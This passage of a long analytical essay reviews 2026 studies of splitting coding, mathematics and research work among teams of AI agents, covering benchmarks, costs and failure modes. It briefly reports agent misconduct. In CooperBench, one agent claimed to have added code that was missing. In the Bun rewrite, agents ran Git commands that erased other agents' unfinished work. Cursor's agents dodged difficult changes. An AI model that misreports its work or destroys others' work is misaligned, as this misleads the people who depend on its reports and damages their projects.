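The study's numerical score for task complexity doesn't separate the best case from the worst, which is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to count divisible tasks. Finance Agent scores 0.407 and PlanCraft 0.419. The researchers explain the opposite outcomes by how well the two tasks decompose. They are probably right, but they reached that explanation by reading the agents' records after the runs, and a count of divisible work would need a measure that can be applied beforehand. The two coding benchmarks also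 used only 20 tasks per combination, too few to read much into small differences.

### Teams that don't divide the work

Some equal-budget tests of teams have little to do with splitting tasks. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic. Both systems ran on the same small 7-billion-parameter model. An automatic search improved each system's instructions, with the same limit on total model calls for each.

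On 134 simulated household tasks, the team succeeded 76.9 per cent of the time and the single agent 75.4 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.80). The team used 1.8 times as many calls per task. The search had left the planner and the critic with no special instructions, and the critic never changed what the executor did. On a simulated shopping site, the team did somewhat worse than the single agent, though this too could be chance.

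These three roles all worked on the same step of the same task. The result is evidence against routinely adding a planner and critic to a small model, but it is not evidence about jobs with separate parts.

Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, found the same weakness in more ambitious systems. They compared six frameworks that automatically design teams of agents with a single model that answers five times and takes the majority answer. This baseline is stronger than one agent working once because it combines independent attempts. On standard benchmarks, the majority vote usually did as well as the frameworks or better, often for less than a tenth of the cost. The main exception was a set of very hard mathematics questions, where some frameworks helped the stronger models.

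The frameworks might have failed because the benchmarks had nothing to divide, so Jwalapuram and colleagues built a task that can be split. Each problem contains 30 days of share prices for several companies, mixed with irrelevant data, and the trades of several investors. The system has to find the dates on which each investor could have reached a given profit or loss, and then which investor reached it first or last. The work for each investor is a chain of steps, but it doesn't depend on the work for the others until the final comparison.

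GPT-5 got 57.0 per cent of these problems right with the majority vote. The researchers then designed a split by hand. One agent turns the problem into a structured list. For each investor, a second agent finds the relevant prices and a third does the sums from that short extract, with all the investors handled in parallel. With this split, GPT-5 got 96.5 per cent right. Anchan and Sen put the total cost at about $555, compared with $478 for the vote.

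The automatic frameworks gained at most 6.6 points on the same task, at up to five times the cost. They mostly failed to divide it. In one framework, GPT-5 agents agreed immediately more than 90 per cent of the time on the questions the researchers examined. In another, half of the finished designs just gave the model the same prompt three times and combined the answers. Researchers who tried only these frameworks might have concluded that the investor problems couldn't be usefully split, even though the expert's version gained almost 40 points.

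In the hand-made system, a conventional computer program written by the researchers handed out the subtasks and made the final comparison, which is help that an ordinary team of agents lacks. Some of the gain may come from using exact code for those steps, but Jwalapuram and colleagues didn't measure how much by giving a single agent the same program. Splitting the task barely helped GPT-4o, a weak model, which went from 22.1 to 22.6 per cent because it still misread prices and got sums wrong when it had only a short extract in front of it. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B rose from 26.1 to 36.1 per cent.

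The researchers worked out the expert's way of dividing the task once and reused it on 588 problems with the same structure, much as Baldwin and Clark's design rules are reused across many jobs.

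## Software

Programming is Ho and Denain's main example, though Anthropic found it harder to divide than research. Later tests suggest that both were partly right. Some kinds of work in a software project are much easier to divide than others.

### Rebuilding a program from the outside

The most informative test is in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Cohere. It came close to the condition in Ho and Denain's question. Each worker saw only the subtask that the lead wrote for it, not the description of the whole task or the other workers' conversations, though all the agents worked on one shared set of files.

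The tasks came from ProgramBench, a set of 200 programs ranging from small command-line tools to the video converter FFmpeg. An agent gets some documentation and a copy of the program that it can run but not look inside, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. Hidden tests then score the result.

The researchers ran each arrangement three times with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The lead could start up to five workers and, under brief instructions, decided when to delegate. Under full instructions, a single agent or a team had to plan, then write the code, then check it. The table gives average scores out of 100, and average cost and time per program, for teams whose lead waited while its workers ran.

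| Arrangement | Score | Cost | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, brief instructions | 52.1 | $0.24 | 1.9 |
| Team, brief instructions | 61.8 | $1.28 | 6.5 |
| One agent, full instructions | 57.7 | $0.38 | 2.5 |
| Team, delegates every stage | 63.1 | $2.29 | 9.5 |
| Team, delegates only exploring and planning | 63.4 | $1.12 | 4.7 |
| Team, delegates only writing code | 59.6 | $0.78 | 4.3 |
| Team, delegates only checking | 60.0 | $1.07 | 5.0 |

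Samway and colleagues report that a team cost three to seven times as much as a single agent, and every team in the table also took longer. Better instructions raised the single agent's score by 5.6 points for an extra 14 cents, which was more than half of what the first team gained for an extra dollar. Teams were faster when the lead kept working alongside its workers, but with brief instructions their score fell to 55.9. The lead often acted on partial results or finished before its workers had reported.

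Exploring the original program was the best stage to delegate. The workers ran it with different inputs and reported what it did, and the lead then wrote and checked the new version alone. This team scored as well as the one that delegated everything, at half the cost. The lead that delegated everything gave out about four subtasks per program before anyone wrote code and about four more afterwards.

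Findings are easy to combine. If one worker learns how the program prints dates and another learns what it does when a file is missing, the lead can use both facts, and neither worker needs to know about the other. Code is harder to combine because somebody has to know enough about both pieces to make them fit together.

Samway and colleagues saw this difference when they fixed the number of workers at 2, 4, 8 or 16. They kept Sol as the lead but ran the workers on Luna, a much cheaper model. Each increase in the number of explorers raised the score, by 2.2 points in total from two to sixteen. Each explorer ran the original program about seven times regardless of team size, so the team's total rose from 15 runs to 109, while the lead still wrote nearly all the code.

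Adding code-writers beyond four did not help. With a larger team, the lead explored no more than before and divided the same plan into smaller pieces. The average assignment shrank from about 1,400 characters to 400, and the workers' share of the edits rose from 54 to 85 per cent. The workers' weaker model therefore wrote more of the program, with no more information about what the program should do. At the end, the lead ran the original program five or six times to check the result, whether it had two modules to combine or sixteen. Collisions were not the problem, because the workers almost never wrote to the same file.

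These were single runs, and the drop of 1.5 points between four and sixteen code-writers is within the margin of error. With stronger workers, adding more might have kept helping for longer. But teams of only Sol agents didn't clearly improve either when the researchers raised the limit from five workers to twenty, though their leads added at most three more workers.

The study also didn't give single agents the same budget as teams. Sol working alone with full instructions stopped after about 22 tool calls, and it might have done better if made to explore for longer. The closest to an equal-budget comparison is between a Sol lead with Luna explorers, which scored 60.1 at 40 cents per program, and Sol alone, which scored 57.7 at 38 cents. When Luna wrote code instead of exploring, the team scored 56.4, lower than Sol alone.

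Other models gained less consistently. Claude Haiku 4.5 delegated readily, but its teams scored no higher than a single agent and cost about twice as much. On a sample of 30 programs, Gemini 3.7 Flash gained nothing from a team. Its successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gained 2 or 3 points when the lead agent waited for its workers, and Claude Opus 4.8 gained 5.9 points. The sample is small, but the results fit the view that newer models use teams better.

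### When the design comes with the task

On a different benchmark, Commit0, delegating the code-writing stage worked best in eight of the ten settings that Samway and colleagues tried. The agent has to write a Python library from scratch, but it is given the list of files, the name of every function and all the tests. The design is already done and there is little left to discover, so the remaining work is to fill in many separate functions, which takes almost no effort to check. The result is only suggestive, because each setting was run once on only 16 libraries, and Sol alone got a perfect score on 12 of them.

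In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, Geng and Neubig (2026) used the same libraries with older models, which had more room to improve. They organised the agents around Git, the tool that most programmers use to combine their work. Each person edits a separate copy of the project, saves a set of changes as a "commit", and merges it into the main version. If two people change the same lines, Git reports a merge conflict and someone has to decide what those lines should contain.

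In Geng and Neubig's system, a manager agent works out which files depend on which and gives each engineer agent a group of files whose dependencies are finished. The engineers work in separate copies of the code and test their changes before merging. If an engineer's changes cause a conflict, that engineer has to fix it.

With four engineer agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 59.1 per cent of the tests, compared with 53.1 per cent for a single agent. GLM 4.7 gained 3.6 points and MiniMax 2.5 gained 14.7. On PaperBench, where agents write the code to reproduce a research paper, two engineer agents raised Sonnet's score from 57.2 to 63.3 and MiniMax's from 10.5 to 36.1. MiniMax, the model with the weakest single agent, gained the most.

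Splitting the work didn't save time. Sonnet's four engineers took 26 minutes per library, while the single agent took under 12, at about a quarter of the cost. The engineers worked in parallel, but their changes had to be merged into the main version one at a time, with tests each time. Geng and Neubig argue that a single agent can't match the team's results by working longer, because doubling its limit from 100 steps to 200 barely helped. But on PaperBench, Sonnet averaged only 67 steps under the lower limit, so raising the limit would often have made no difference.

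The engineers did worse without separate copies. When they shared one copy and were told to keep out of each other's files, Sonnet's score on the libraries fell to 56.1, still above the single agent's. On PaperBench it fell to 55.5, below the single agent's, probably because a research paper doesn't list the files the program should have. The manager had to decide how to divide the program into files, and the engineers edited each other's anyway.

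Four engineers did better than two on the libraries, but eight did worse. What the manager assigned could matter more than how many engineers it had. In one run on a machine-learning library called minitorch, the manager assigned an engineer to the file that computes derivatives, which many of the tests need, and the team passed 34.3 per cent of the tests. In another run, several engineers worked on other parts of the library but the manager never assigned that file, and the team passed 8.7 per cent, half of what a single agent managed.

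### Two features in the same code

In both of those studies, a lead could keep related work together. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has no lead and deliberately uses work that overlaps. In each of its 652 tasks, two agents add different features to the same open-source project. The features are compatible, but in 77 per cent of tasks the human-written solutions change the same code in conflicting ways. The agents work in separate copies of the project and can message each other at any time. They succeed only if their changes merge and both features pass their tests.

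Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded 25 per cent of the time, about half as often as a single agent that built both features. In a smaller trial with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 with three and 30.0 with four. Some decline is inevitable if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. But if each agent had done as well individually as those in the pairs, groups of three would have succeeded on about 57 per cent of tasks and groups of four on about 47 per cent, so working together still got harder as the group grew.

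The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. Messaging significantly reduced merge conflicts for most of the models, but none of them completed significantly more tasks than when they couldn't communicate. The agents mostly used messages to settle who would edit which lines. In one case, two agents agreed on line numbers but never discussed what values their code should use. Their changes merged cleanly, but the combined program failed.

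Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures to find the causes. In 42 per cent, an agent ignored what it had been told about its partner's work. For example, one agent announced exactly where it would add some code, and the other wrote its part as though that code wouldn't exist. In 32 per cent, an agent didn't do what it had promised. One said it had added a check at certain lines, but the check was missing from the merged program. Its partner couldn't have known, because it had no access to the other agent's copy of the code. The remaining 26 per cent were failures to communicate, such as a direct question that got no answer.

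A sensible lead would give both features to one agent, or have the second agent start after the first had finished. CooperBench therefore tests how well agents cope with a bad division of work, and provides little evidence of how often programmers have to make one. It shows that letting agents talk is a poor substitute for dividing the work well. Samway and colleagues found much the same with newer models. When workers and leads could exchange messages during a job, teams of Sol agents did no better, and teams of Luna agents scored 4 to 7 points lower.

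### Sixteen agents and a compiler

A much larger project ran into the same problem halfway through and overcame it. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a machine can run. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, wanted it to compile Linux. The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, cost just under $20,000, and produced 100,000 lines of code.

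The team had no lead. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file with the task's name, and Git stopped a second agent from claiming the same one. The agent then did the work, merged it with the other agents' work, and released its claim. Each new session began with no memory of earlier ones, so the agents kept notes on progress and failed approaches. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents usually resolved them.

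For most of the project, Carlini had test suites with hundreds of small programs that the compiler should handle. Dividing the work was easy while many tests were failing, because each agent could pick a different one. Once the compiler passed 99 per cent of the tests, each agent tried to get a different small open-source project to compile.

When the sixteen agents moved on to compiling Linux, they became about as useful as one. The only test was whether Linux compiled into a working system, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes.

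Carlini got the agents making progress again by using GCC, an established compiler that already handles Linux. He wrote a test that compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the new compiler. If the result worked, the new compiler had compiled its files correctly. If it failed, the agent could switch some of those files back to GCC and try again. By halving the candidates each time, an agent could find one miscompiled file among 1,000 in about ten tries. Because each agent had a different selection, each found different bugs.

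The task and the agents hadn't changed, but the agents could now divide the work because GCC let them check whether one piece was right while the rest was still wrong. The clicks in Simon's faulty safe serve the same purpose. The files still weren't fully independent, because some pairs worked individually but failed together, and the agents had to search for these afterwards.

Few projects have a finished, correct version of the thing they are trying to build. The compiler also had limits that more agents didn't remove. It still used GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the code it produced ran more slowly than code from GCC with all optimisations turned off. Towards the end, new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but didn't fully succeed.

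### Hundreds of agents at Cursor

Cursor, a company that sells programming tools, has run larger teams than this. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) describes a first design in which all the agents were equals and coordinated through one shared file, which an agent had to lock before changing. Agents failed to release the lock or held it too long, and twenty of them got as much done as two or three. Carlini's agents used locks without this trouble, probably because each task had its own. Removing the locks at Cursor helped a little, but with nobody in charge the agents avoided difficult work and made small, safe changes.

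Cursor then gave agents different roles. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a version in which a planner owns the whole goal and can hand parts of it to subplanners, which can divide them further. Workers do the individual tasks. A worker knows nothing about the larger system and talks to nobody. It edits its own copy of the project and sends back one report of its results, concerns and discoveries.

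This is about as little shared context as a worker can have, and the approach also worked at scale. Hundreds of agents spent about a week writing a web browser of more than a million lines, making around 1,000 commits an hour at their peak. Lin told the programmer and blogger Simon Willison that most commits had no merge conflicts because the system divided the tasks well. The browser worked in part, but Cursor itself says it fell far short of polished software.

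Cursor tried two forms of quality control that slowed everything down. An agent that checked and merged all the workers' changes became a bottleneck, with hundreds of workers waiting for it. Cursor also required every commit to be free of errors, so a single typo could halt the whole project while many agents rushed to fix it and interfered with each other's changes, much as Carlini's agents had when working on Linux. Cursor dropped both measures and accepted a small, steady number of errors. The idea was that an agent could fix them before each release.

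#### The same job with better tools

In July 2026, Cursor compared its old system with a new one by having each rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, without the source code or internet access (Lin, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*). Cursor measured their progress with a hidden set of millions of database queries.

With the Grok 4.5 model in every role, the old system made 68,000 commits in two hours, about 70 times the new one's pace, but most of this effort was wasted. The old system had more than 70,000 merge conflicts before Cursor paused it, including 7,771 in one file, from 1,173 agents. The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours, with at most 47 in any file. The old system also split the program into 54 packages, three of them separate attempts at handling SQL, the database query language. The new one settled early on nine packages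 and kept to them.

Lin traces the trouble to a few kinds of failure, and the new system has a remedy for each.

| Failure | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Two planners unknowingly design the same thing in different ways | Planners make the design decisions themselves, and no two parts of the plan may settle the same question |
| Two planners keep reversing each other's changes | Agents record decisions in shared documents, and a separate agent reconciles any that disagree |
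| Workers collide in a file, then overwrite a colleague's change or give up their own | A neutral agent merges both changes |
| Popular files keep growing and attract more collisions | Workers flag the file, and another agent splits it while new changes wait |

Only the second remedy gives agents much more to read. It adds a record of decisions, which is a small part of the other agents' context. Cursor also gave every agent a short guide that the agents maintained. The guide had a strict length limit, unlike Brooks's five-foot workbook.

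After four hours, the new system passed 73 to 85 per cent of the queries, depending on the models, and the old one passed 11 to 77 per cent. Every version of the new system eventually passed them all. The new system also wrote much less code. With Claude Fable 5 as planner, both systems reached 100 per cent, but the old one wrote 64,305 lines and the new one wrote 9,908.

The task, the models and the time limit were the same, so this is good evidence that the tools around a team affect how far it can divide its work. It is weaker evidence that a team was needed, because Lin gives no score for a single agent on the same task. He does suspect that the benefit comes more from keeping each agent's context small than from working in parallel. SQLite is also widely used and its source code is public, so the models had probably seen that code in training.

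Planning took a small share of the tokens but needed the better model. The cheapest run, with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's Composer 2.5 as the workers, cost $1,339, while GPT-5.5 in both roles cost $10,565. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* gives $5,153 for Opus 4.8 in both roles. Cheap workers did well here but did badly at writing code for Samway and colleagues. Cursor's workers had detailed instructions based on a complete manual, whereas Samway's had to rely on what the lead had found by running the program.

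A newer model didn't necessarily make a better team. Lin also wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol, but it fell into runaway spirals that the other models hadn't shown, apparently because it took strongly worded instructions too literally. He had no time to rewrite the instructions, so he used GPT-5.5 instead.

### Moving a program to another language

Translating an existing program into a new language may be the large software job that is easiest to split among agents. Anthropic says the work divides well because there can be thousands of separate files, the old code specifies exactly what the new code should do, and the old tests can often be used to check the result. Each failed test or file that won't compile becomes the next task for an agent.

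Its main example is Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. Jarred Sumner, who co-founded Bun, used agents to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust. The agents wrote about a million lines of code in under two weeks, for around $165,000, and the result passed all of Bun's existing tests before it replaced the old version. Nineteen new bugs then turned up, and the team has fixed them. Anthropic estimates that a project of this size used to cost $3 million to $4 million and take four years.

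Sumner settled the shared decisions before the agents started. Working with Claude, he prepared a rulebook for translating each Zig construct into Rust, a map of which files depended on which, and a list of places where direct translation wouldn't work. He then tested the rules on three files. One agent followed the rulebook, another translated freely as an experienced Rust programmer would, and a third compared the results. The test exposed two serious problems that would otherwise have spread through all 1,448 files. Later, when reviewers kept finding the same mistake, Sumner changed the rule and had the agents retranslate the affected files.

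Despite a good plan, the agents interfered with each other's work through shared tools. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes Sumner on agents that ran Git commands which hid or erased other agents' unfinished work. The project was too big to give every agent its own copy on the disk, so he made four copies with 16 agents in each, and banned those commands. He also banned compiling during translation, because it took minutes each time. Later, a single process compiled all the agents' changes together.

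Cursor had a similar experience when its agents moved part of its own product from one web framework to another. The job took over three weeks, added 266,000 lines of code and removed 193,000. When Lin reported it, the changes were passing the early automatic checks but still needed careful review.

These accounts come from companies describing their own successes. Sumner (2026) discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and that he works there. But the tests and the bug count are fairly concrete evidence, and it makes sense that a migration can be split among workers, because the old program already contains the decisions they would otherwise have to make separately, and any worker can look them up.

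### Design, and changes that cross boundaries

A migration that also redesigns the program loses some of this advantage. Mike Krieger, who co-leads a product group at Anthropic, used hundreds of agents to turn a Python program into 165,000 lines of TypeScript with a new structure. He couldn't test the rules as Sumner had, by comparing two translations of the same file line by line, so he ran the whole migration, changed the rules and workflow based on the result, threw the code away and started again. He kept the third version. The work within each run was highly parallel, but the three runs had to happen one after another.

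Poor early decisions held back the agents building Cursor's browser. Their first version could display simple pages, but its structure was unfit to grow into a full browser. Lin blames the original instructions. A later run reorganised the code into many self-contained packages, which left the project badly broken for a few days. Afterwards the agents worked several times as fast because they spent far less time waiting for code to compile. The boundaries between packages helped even though agents added them late, but somebody first had to decide where they should go.

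Changes to code that everything else depends on are hard for a related reason. Cursor's agents avoided core code even when it needed to change, a habit that Lin thinks models learned from working on people's existing projects. The new system lets an agent make such a change if it leaves a comment explaining why. Code that relied on the old version then fails to compile, and agents that run into these errors read the comment and update their own code. This alerts only the agents affected, which takes less work than telling hundreds of agents. But agents get no such alert if their code still compiles after the change. For example, if a function starts returning prices in cents instead of dollars, every part that uses it may still compile but be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

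How easily programming can be split among agents therefore depends a lot on the project's stage. Agents that know little of each other's work can explore an existing program, fix independent failing tests, translate files under agreed rules, and fill in code behind fixed interfaces. Choosing the structure and changing it later are better left to one agent, or a few that share most of their context. A new project is probably hardest to split at the start, when nobody has settled the interfaces, and again near the end, when the easy tests pass and each new feature touches code that others rely on.

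## Mathematics and scientific research

Computer-checked mathematics is probably the easiest kind of difficult work to divide among agents. Mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks every step. This makes mismatches between parts much harder to miss than in code, which can compile even when one part returns prices in cents and another expects dollars.

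### A theorem as an interface

The formal statement of a theorem lists everything the theorem assumes and exactly what follows. An agent using the theorem needs only the statement, which may be ten lines long even if the proof runs to thousands. Similarly, a programmer can use one of Parnas's modules without knowing the design decisions hidden inside it. The agent doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, because Lean rejects incorrect proofs.

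*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that relies on this property. An agent posts a statement with a description in ordinary language so that other agents can search for it. Nobody can change the statement afterwards, and any agent can submit a proof. The proof may use other statements on the platform, including ones nobody has proved yet.

Their main example is a theorem about cubes that Hao Huang proved in 2019. If someone chooses more than half the corners of an n-dimensional cube, at least one chosen corner must have √n or more chosen neighbours. On an ordinary cube, any five of the eight corners include one with at least two neighbours among the five. The proof represents the cube as a matrix, a square table of numbers with one row and one column for each corner. It then uses three lemmas about eigenvalues, which are numbers that mathematicians calculate from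 such a table:

- Half of this matrix's eigenvalues are √n and the other half are −√n.
- After someone deletes d rows and the matching columns, the largest remaining eigenvalue is at least as large as the (d + 1)th largest eigenvalue of the original.
- The largest eigenvalue is never greater than the largest number of neighbours that any corner still has.

The cube has 2^n corners, so keeping one more than half of them means deleting 2^(n−1) − 1 rows. By the second lemma, the largest remaining eigenvalue is at least the original matrix's 2^(n−1)th largest, which is √n by the first lemma. By the third lemma, some kept corner therefore has at least √n kept neighbours.

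Three agents could prove these lemmas while a fourth combined them, and none would need to see another's proof. The fourth could prove that the theorem holds if the lemmas do without waiting for the others, and the platform would mark the theorem as proved once the last lemma was done. Formal statements therefore remove much of the need for agents to work in a set order, as well as much of the need to share information.

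Formal statements are still an imperfect interface between agents. Lean can check that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Chen, Lu and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43 per cent of proved statements were faithful to the original mathematics. During the work on Huang's theorem, one agent relied on a false lemma that left out a boundary case, and had to post a corrected version after a second agent disproved it. If two agents formalise the same lemma in incompatible ways, neither can build on the other's version.

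For this reason, a person has to approve the goal, the definitions behind it and a few milestone lemmas before the agents start. These are usually copied from a paper or textbook. An agent that sees only the Lean code translates each statement back into ordinary mathematics, so the person can compare it with the source. The agents can then invent any other lemmas. A badly chosen lemma may waste their time, but it can't make Lean accept a false proof.

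### Fermat's Last Theorem

The best-documented test of this approach is the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic published in September 2026. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Since 2024, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has led a project with five years of funding to formalise a proof of the theorem. A team of Claude agents formalised one in 11 days in August 2026.

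The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They also duplicated each other's work, according to DAPLab, a group at Columbia University whose members helped to build Prove2Me. These attempts contributed about 7 per cent of the final proof, excluding boilerplate.

The agents succeeded after the team moved them to Prove2Me. The platform kept a graph showing which statements depended on which others, and agents used it to decide what to prove next. An agent could work on an unproved statement while knowing little about the rest of the project. Dozens of agents worked in parallel and proved about 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof uses about 29,500. They wrote around six billion tokens, or roughly 200,000 per theorem, including planning and reviewing.

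The failed attempts aren't a controlled comparison, and Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who started the project, also leads the Columbia group that developed the platform. Still, the explanation is plausible, because a graph of short statements gives agents the project's state without its full history.

The agents also rarely had to wait for each other. According to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, an agent proved the last open statement at 10 p.m. on the eleventh day, and the rest of the proof, including two of its deepest parts, was complete within seconds. Other agents had already assumed the statement was true and proved the theorems that relied on it.

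Building on unproved statements is risky, so agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones. On the ninth day, they found that a statement in one branch was false as written, corrected it, and finished the whole branch less than three hours later. On the last day, a reviewing agent approved a false lemma because it had relied on an argument instead of a calculation. Another agent calculated a case and found a counterexample before anyone had used the lemma in a proof.

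An agent's own history sometimes mattered too. One agent expected a step to take weeks and handed it to another. The second agent finished it in two hours and 16 minutes, mostly because a proof it had written the previous Friday already contained the hard part in a different form. An agent that had seen only the statements would probably have taken longer.

#### A plan that people had already written

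The agents followed a version of Wiles's argument that Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor had set out in the 1990s, so they didn't have to find a way to prove the theorem. During the run, people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal and sometimes told the agents what to do first, but mathematicians had already divided the argument into large theorems with known proofs. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard says that the result shows what formalisation can now do but teaches us nothing about mathematics.

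The agents had to divide those large theorems into thousands of smaller ones and build up areas of mathematics that Lean's libraries lacked. This took a lot of planning, and agents did nearly all of it. They could plan piece by piece because the existing proof already showed how the largest pieces fitted together.

#### How much of the work the agents duplicated

The proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. Some of the length comes from duplication. About two weeks after the run, Claude compared the proof with human-written Lean and reported that roughly two in five theorem statements in the proof files duplicate a statement in another file word for word. About a fifth of the lines are copies, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Claude attributed this to the agents having proved each theorem in isolation.

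Duplication accounts for a fifth of the proof's 13 million lines, or 2.6 million, and automatically generated boilerplate accounts for about another 2.5 million. Without either, the proof would still be more than three times as long as Mathlib, so duplication explains only part of its length.

Most of what the agents duplicated was small lemmas. About 97 per cent of the theorems they proved on the platform went into the final proof, so they seldom proved an unneeded theorem, though this figure leaves out proofs they abandoned. The word-for-word copies probably took little effort, and copying a short lemma into a file can be easier than agreeing with dozens of other agents on where to keep it.

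But the duplication causes problems later. Compiling the whole proof takes almost six hours on 96 processor cores, and after one upgrade of Lean and Mathlib, 19 per cent of the proof files needed individual repairs. Mathlib avoids this with general lemmas that many proofs can share. Testa explains in *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2* (2026) that such lemmas keep proofs short, but that formulating them is still more of an art than an automated process. Formulating them requires knowing what many other proofs will need. The agents managed with little shared context partly because their proof had to be correct but didn't have to be easy to maintain.

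It is also unclear how many agents a job like this needs. Chen, Lu and colleagues describe an earlier project in which 30,000 agents formalised a combinatorics textbook in a week, producing 130,000 lines at a cost of about $100,000. On Prove2Me, six agents wrote 151,000 lines for a different textbook in 13 days, using two subscriptions at about $200 a month each. The Prove2Me project also used newer models, so we can't tell how much of the saving came from the platform.

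### Axiom Math's formalisations

In October 2026, Axiom Math announced a formal proof of a theorem with a much longer human proof, the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Dozens of agents, directed by Axiom's staff, completed the proof in 24 days. They also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

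More than 100 mathematicians had already divided this proof among themselves, in some 500 articles that fill between 10,000 and 15,000 journal pages. They wrote nearly all of the articles between 1950 and the early 1980s, but nobody had a strategy for the whole problem until the 1970s, and the result includes some duplications and false starts. The agents had the advantage of starting from the finished proof.

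Axiom later formalised the Stacks Project, an online reference work of about 7,654 pages that covers algebra, geometry and number theory. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company gave its agents a loose hierarchy and let them find tasks to do in parallel. Axiom hadn't been sure this approach would work, because the results build on one another and the definitions must not conflict. As on Prove2Me, the agents had to share definitions, among other things.

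### Problems without a known plan

Researchers usually don't have a finished proof to work from, but they may have a partial plan. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had solved the first part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns equations physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The proof builds on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten calls the programme very complicated but without obvious obstacles, and says he believes that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s".

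Witten doesn't see a similar starting point for the second part of the problem, and guesses that a solution is far off. Nobody can test what ten mathematicians like Balaban would have achieved. But whether a programme exists matters, because without one, extra workers have to find out what the steps are before they can each take one.

Google (2026) announced that teams of agents running on Gemini 3.7 Flash had solved seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including a conjecture by Donald Knuth. The announcement didn't compare the teams with single agents, so the results could be due to the model, the teamwork or the amount of computing.

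### Sharing findings without dividing the task

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley, compared teams of communicating agents with the best result from the same number of agents working independently. Every agent had the whole task and the same resources, and the teams had no lead or assigned roles. Each agent in a team claimed a different approach and posted its findings, failures and scores for the others to read. The researchers told agents to adopt another agent's approach only if it was clearly better, and to keep at least one variation of their own.

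One benchmark was ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions. Each game has six to ten levels, and an agent has to work out the rules, the goal and the controls by playing. The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 because newer models now find the benchmark easy. On its own, Sonnet 4.6 solved less than 1 per cent of the games. The second task was to write a program that packs polyominoes, shapes made of joined squares, into the smallest possible rectangle. The third was to build the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4 per cent accuracy.

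| Task | Agents in the team | Best independent agent | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, games solved | 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3, games solved | 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% |
| Packing score, Sonnet 4.6, 3 hours | 3 | 0.883 | 0.945 |
| Packing score, Sonnet 4.6, up to 72 hours | 4 | 0.891 | 0.910 |
| Packing score, Opus 4.6, up to 72 hours | 4 | 0.893 | 0.922 |
| Digit recogniser, size in bytes, 96 hours | 4 | 3,160 | 1,957 |

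Matching the team of five on ARC-AGI-3 would take 33 independent agents and 4.9 times as many tokens. The gain was concentrated in a few games, since the team solved only four of the 25 at least once. On one of these, LP85, the single agent failed in all 64 of its trials, while the team succeeded in 13 of its 20.

The packing scores come from the best run of each kind. For the three-hour test, Park and colleagues ran 60 single agents and 20 teams of three, so both sides used equal agent-hours. Another group had set the previous record of 0.894 with four agents. For the digit recogniser, the smallest program a person had written was 2,461 bytes. The team's program was about a fifth smaller, but none of the independent agents got below 2,461 bytes.

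In the record packing run, one agent noticed that its packings left enclosed gaps, and proposed placing each new piece where it touches as many occupied squares as possible. Its version was slow and barely improved the score. A second agent rebuilt the method from the first agent's message, without reading its code, and made it fast enough to try every orientation of each piece. A third agent then also counted contact with the rectangle's walls.

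Single agents had also tried the contact idea in their three hours but got less far with it. The idea fitted into a short message, but making it work took much more effort. The second agent could do this work because it already understood the whole problem.

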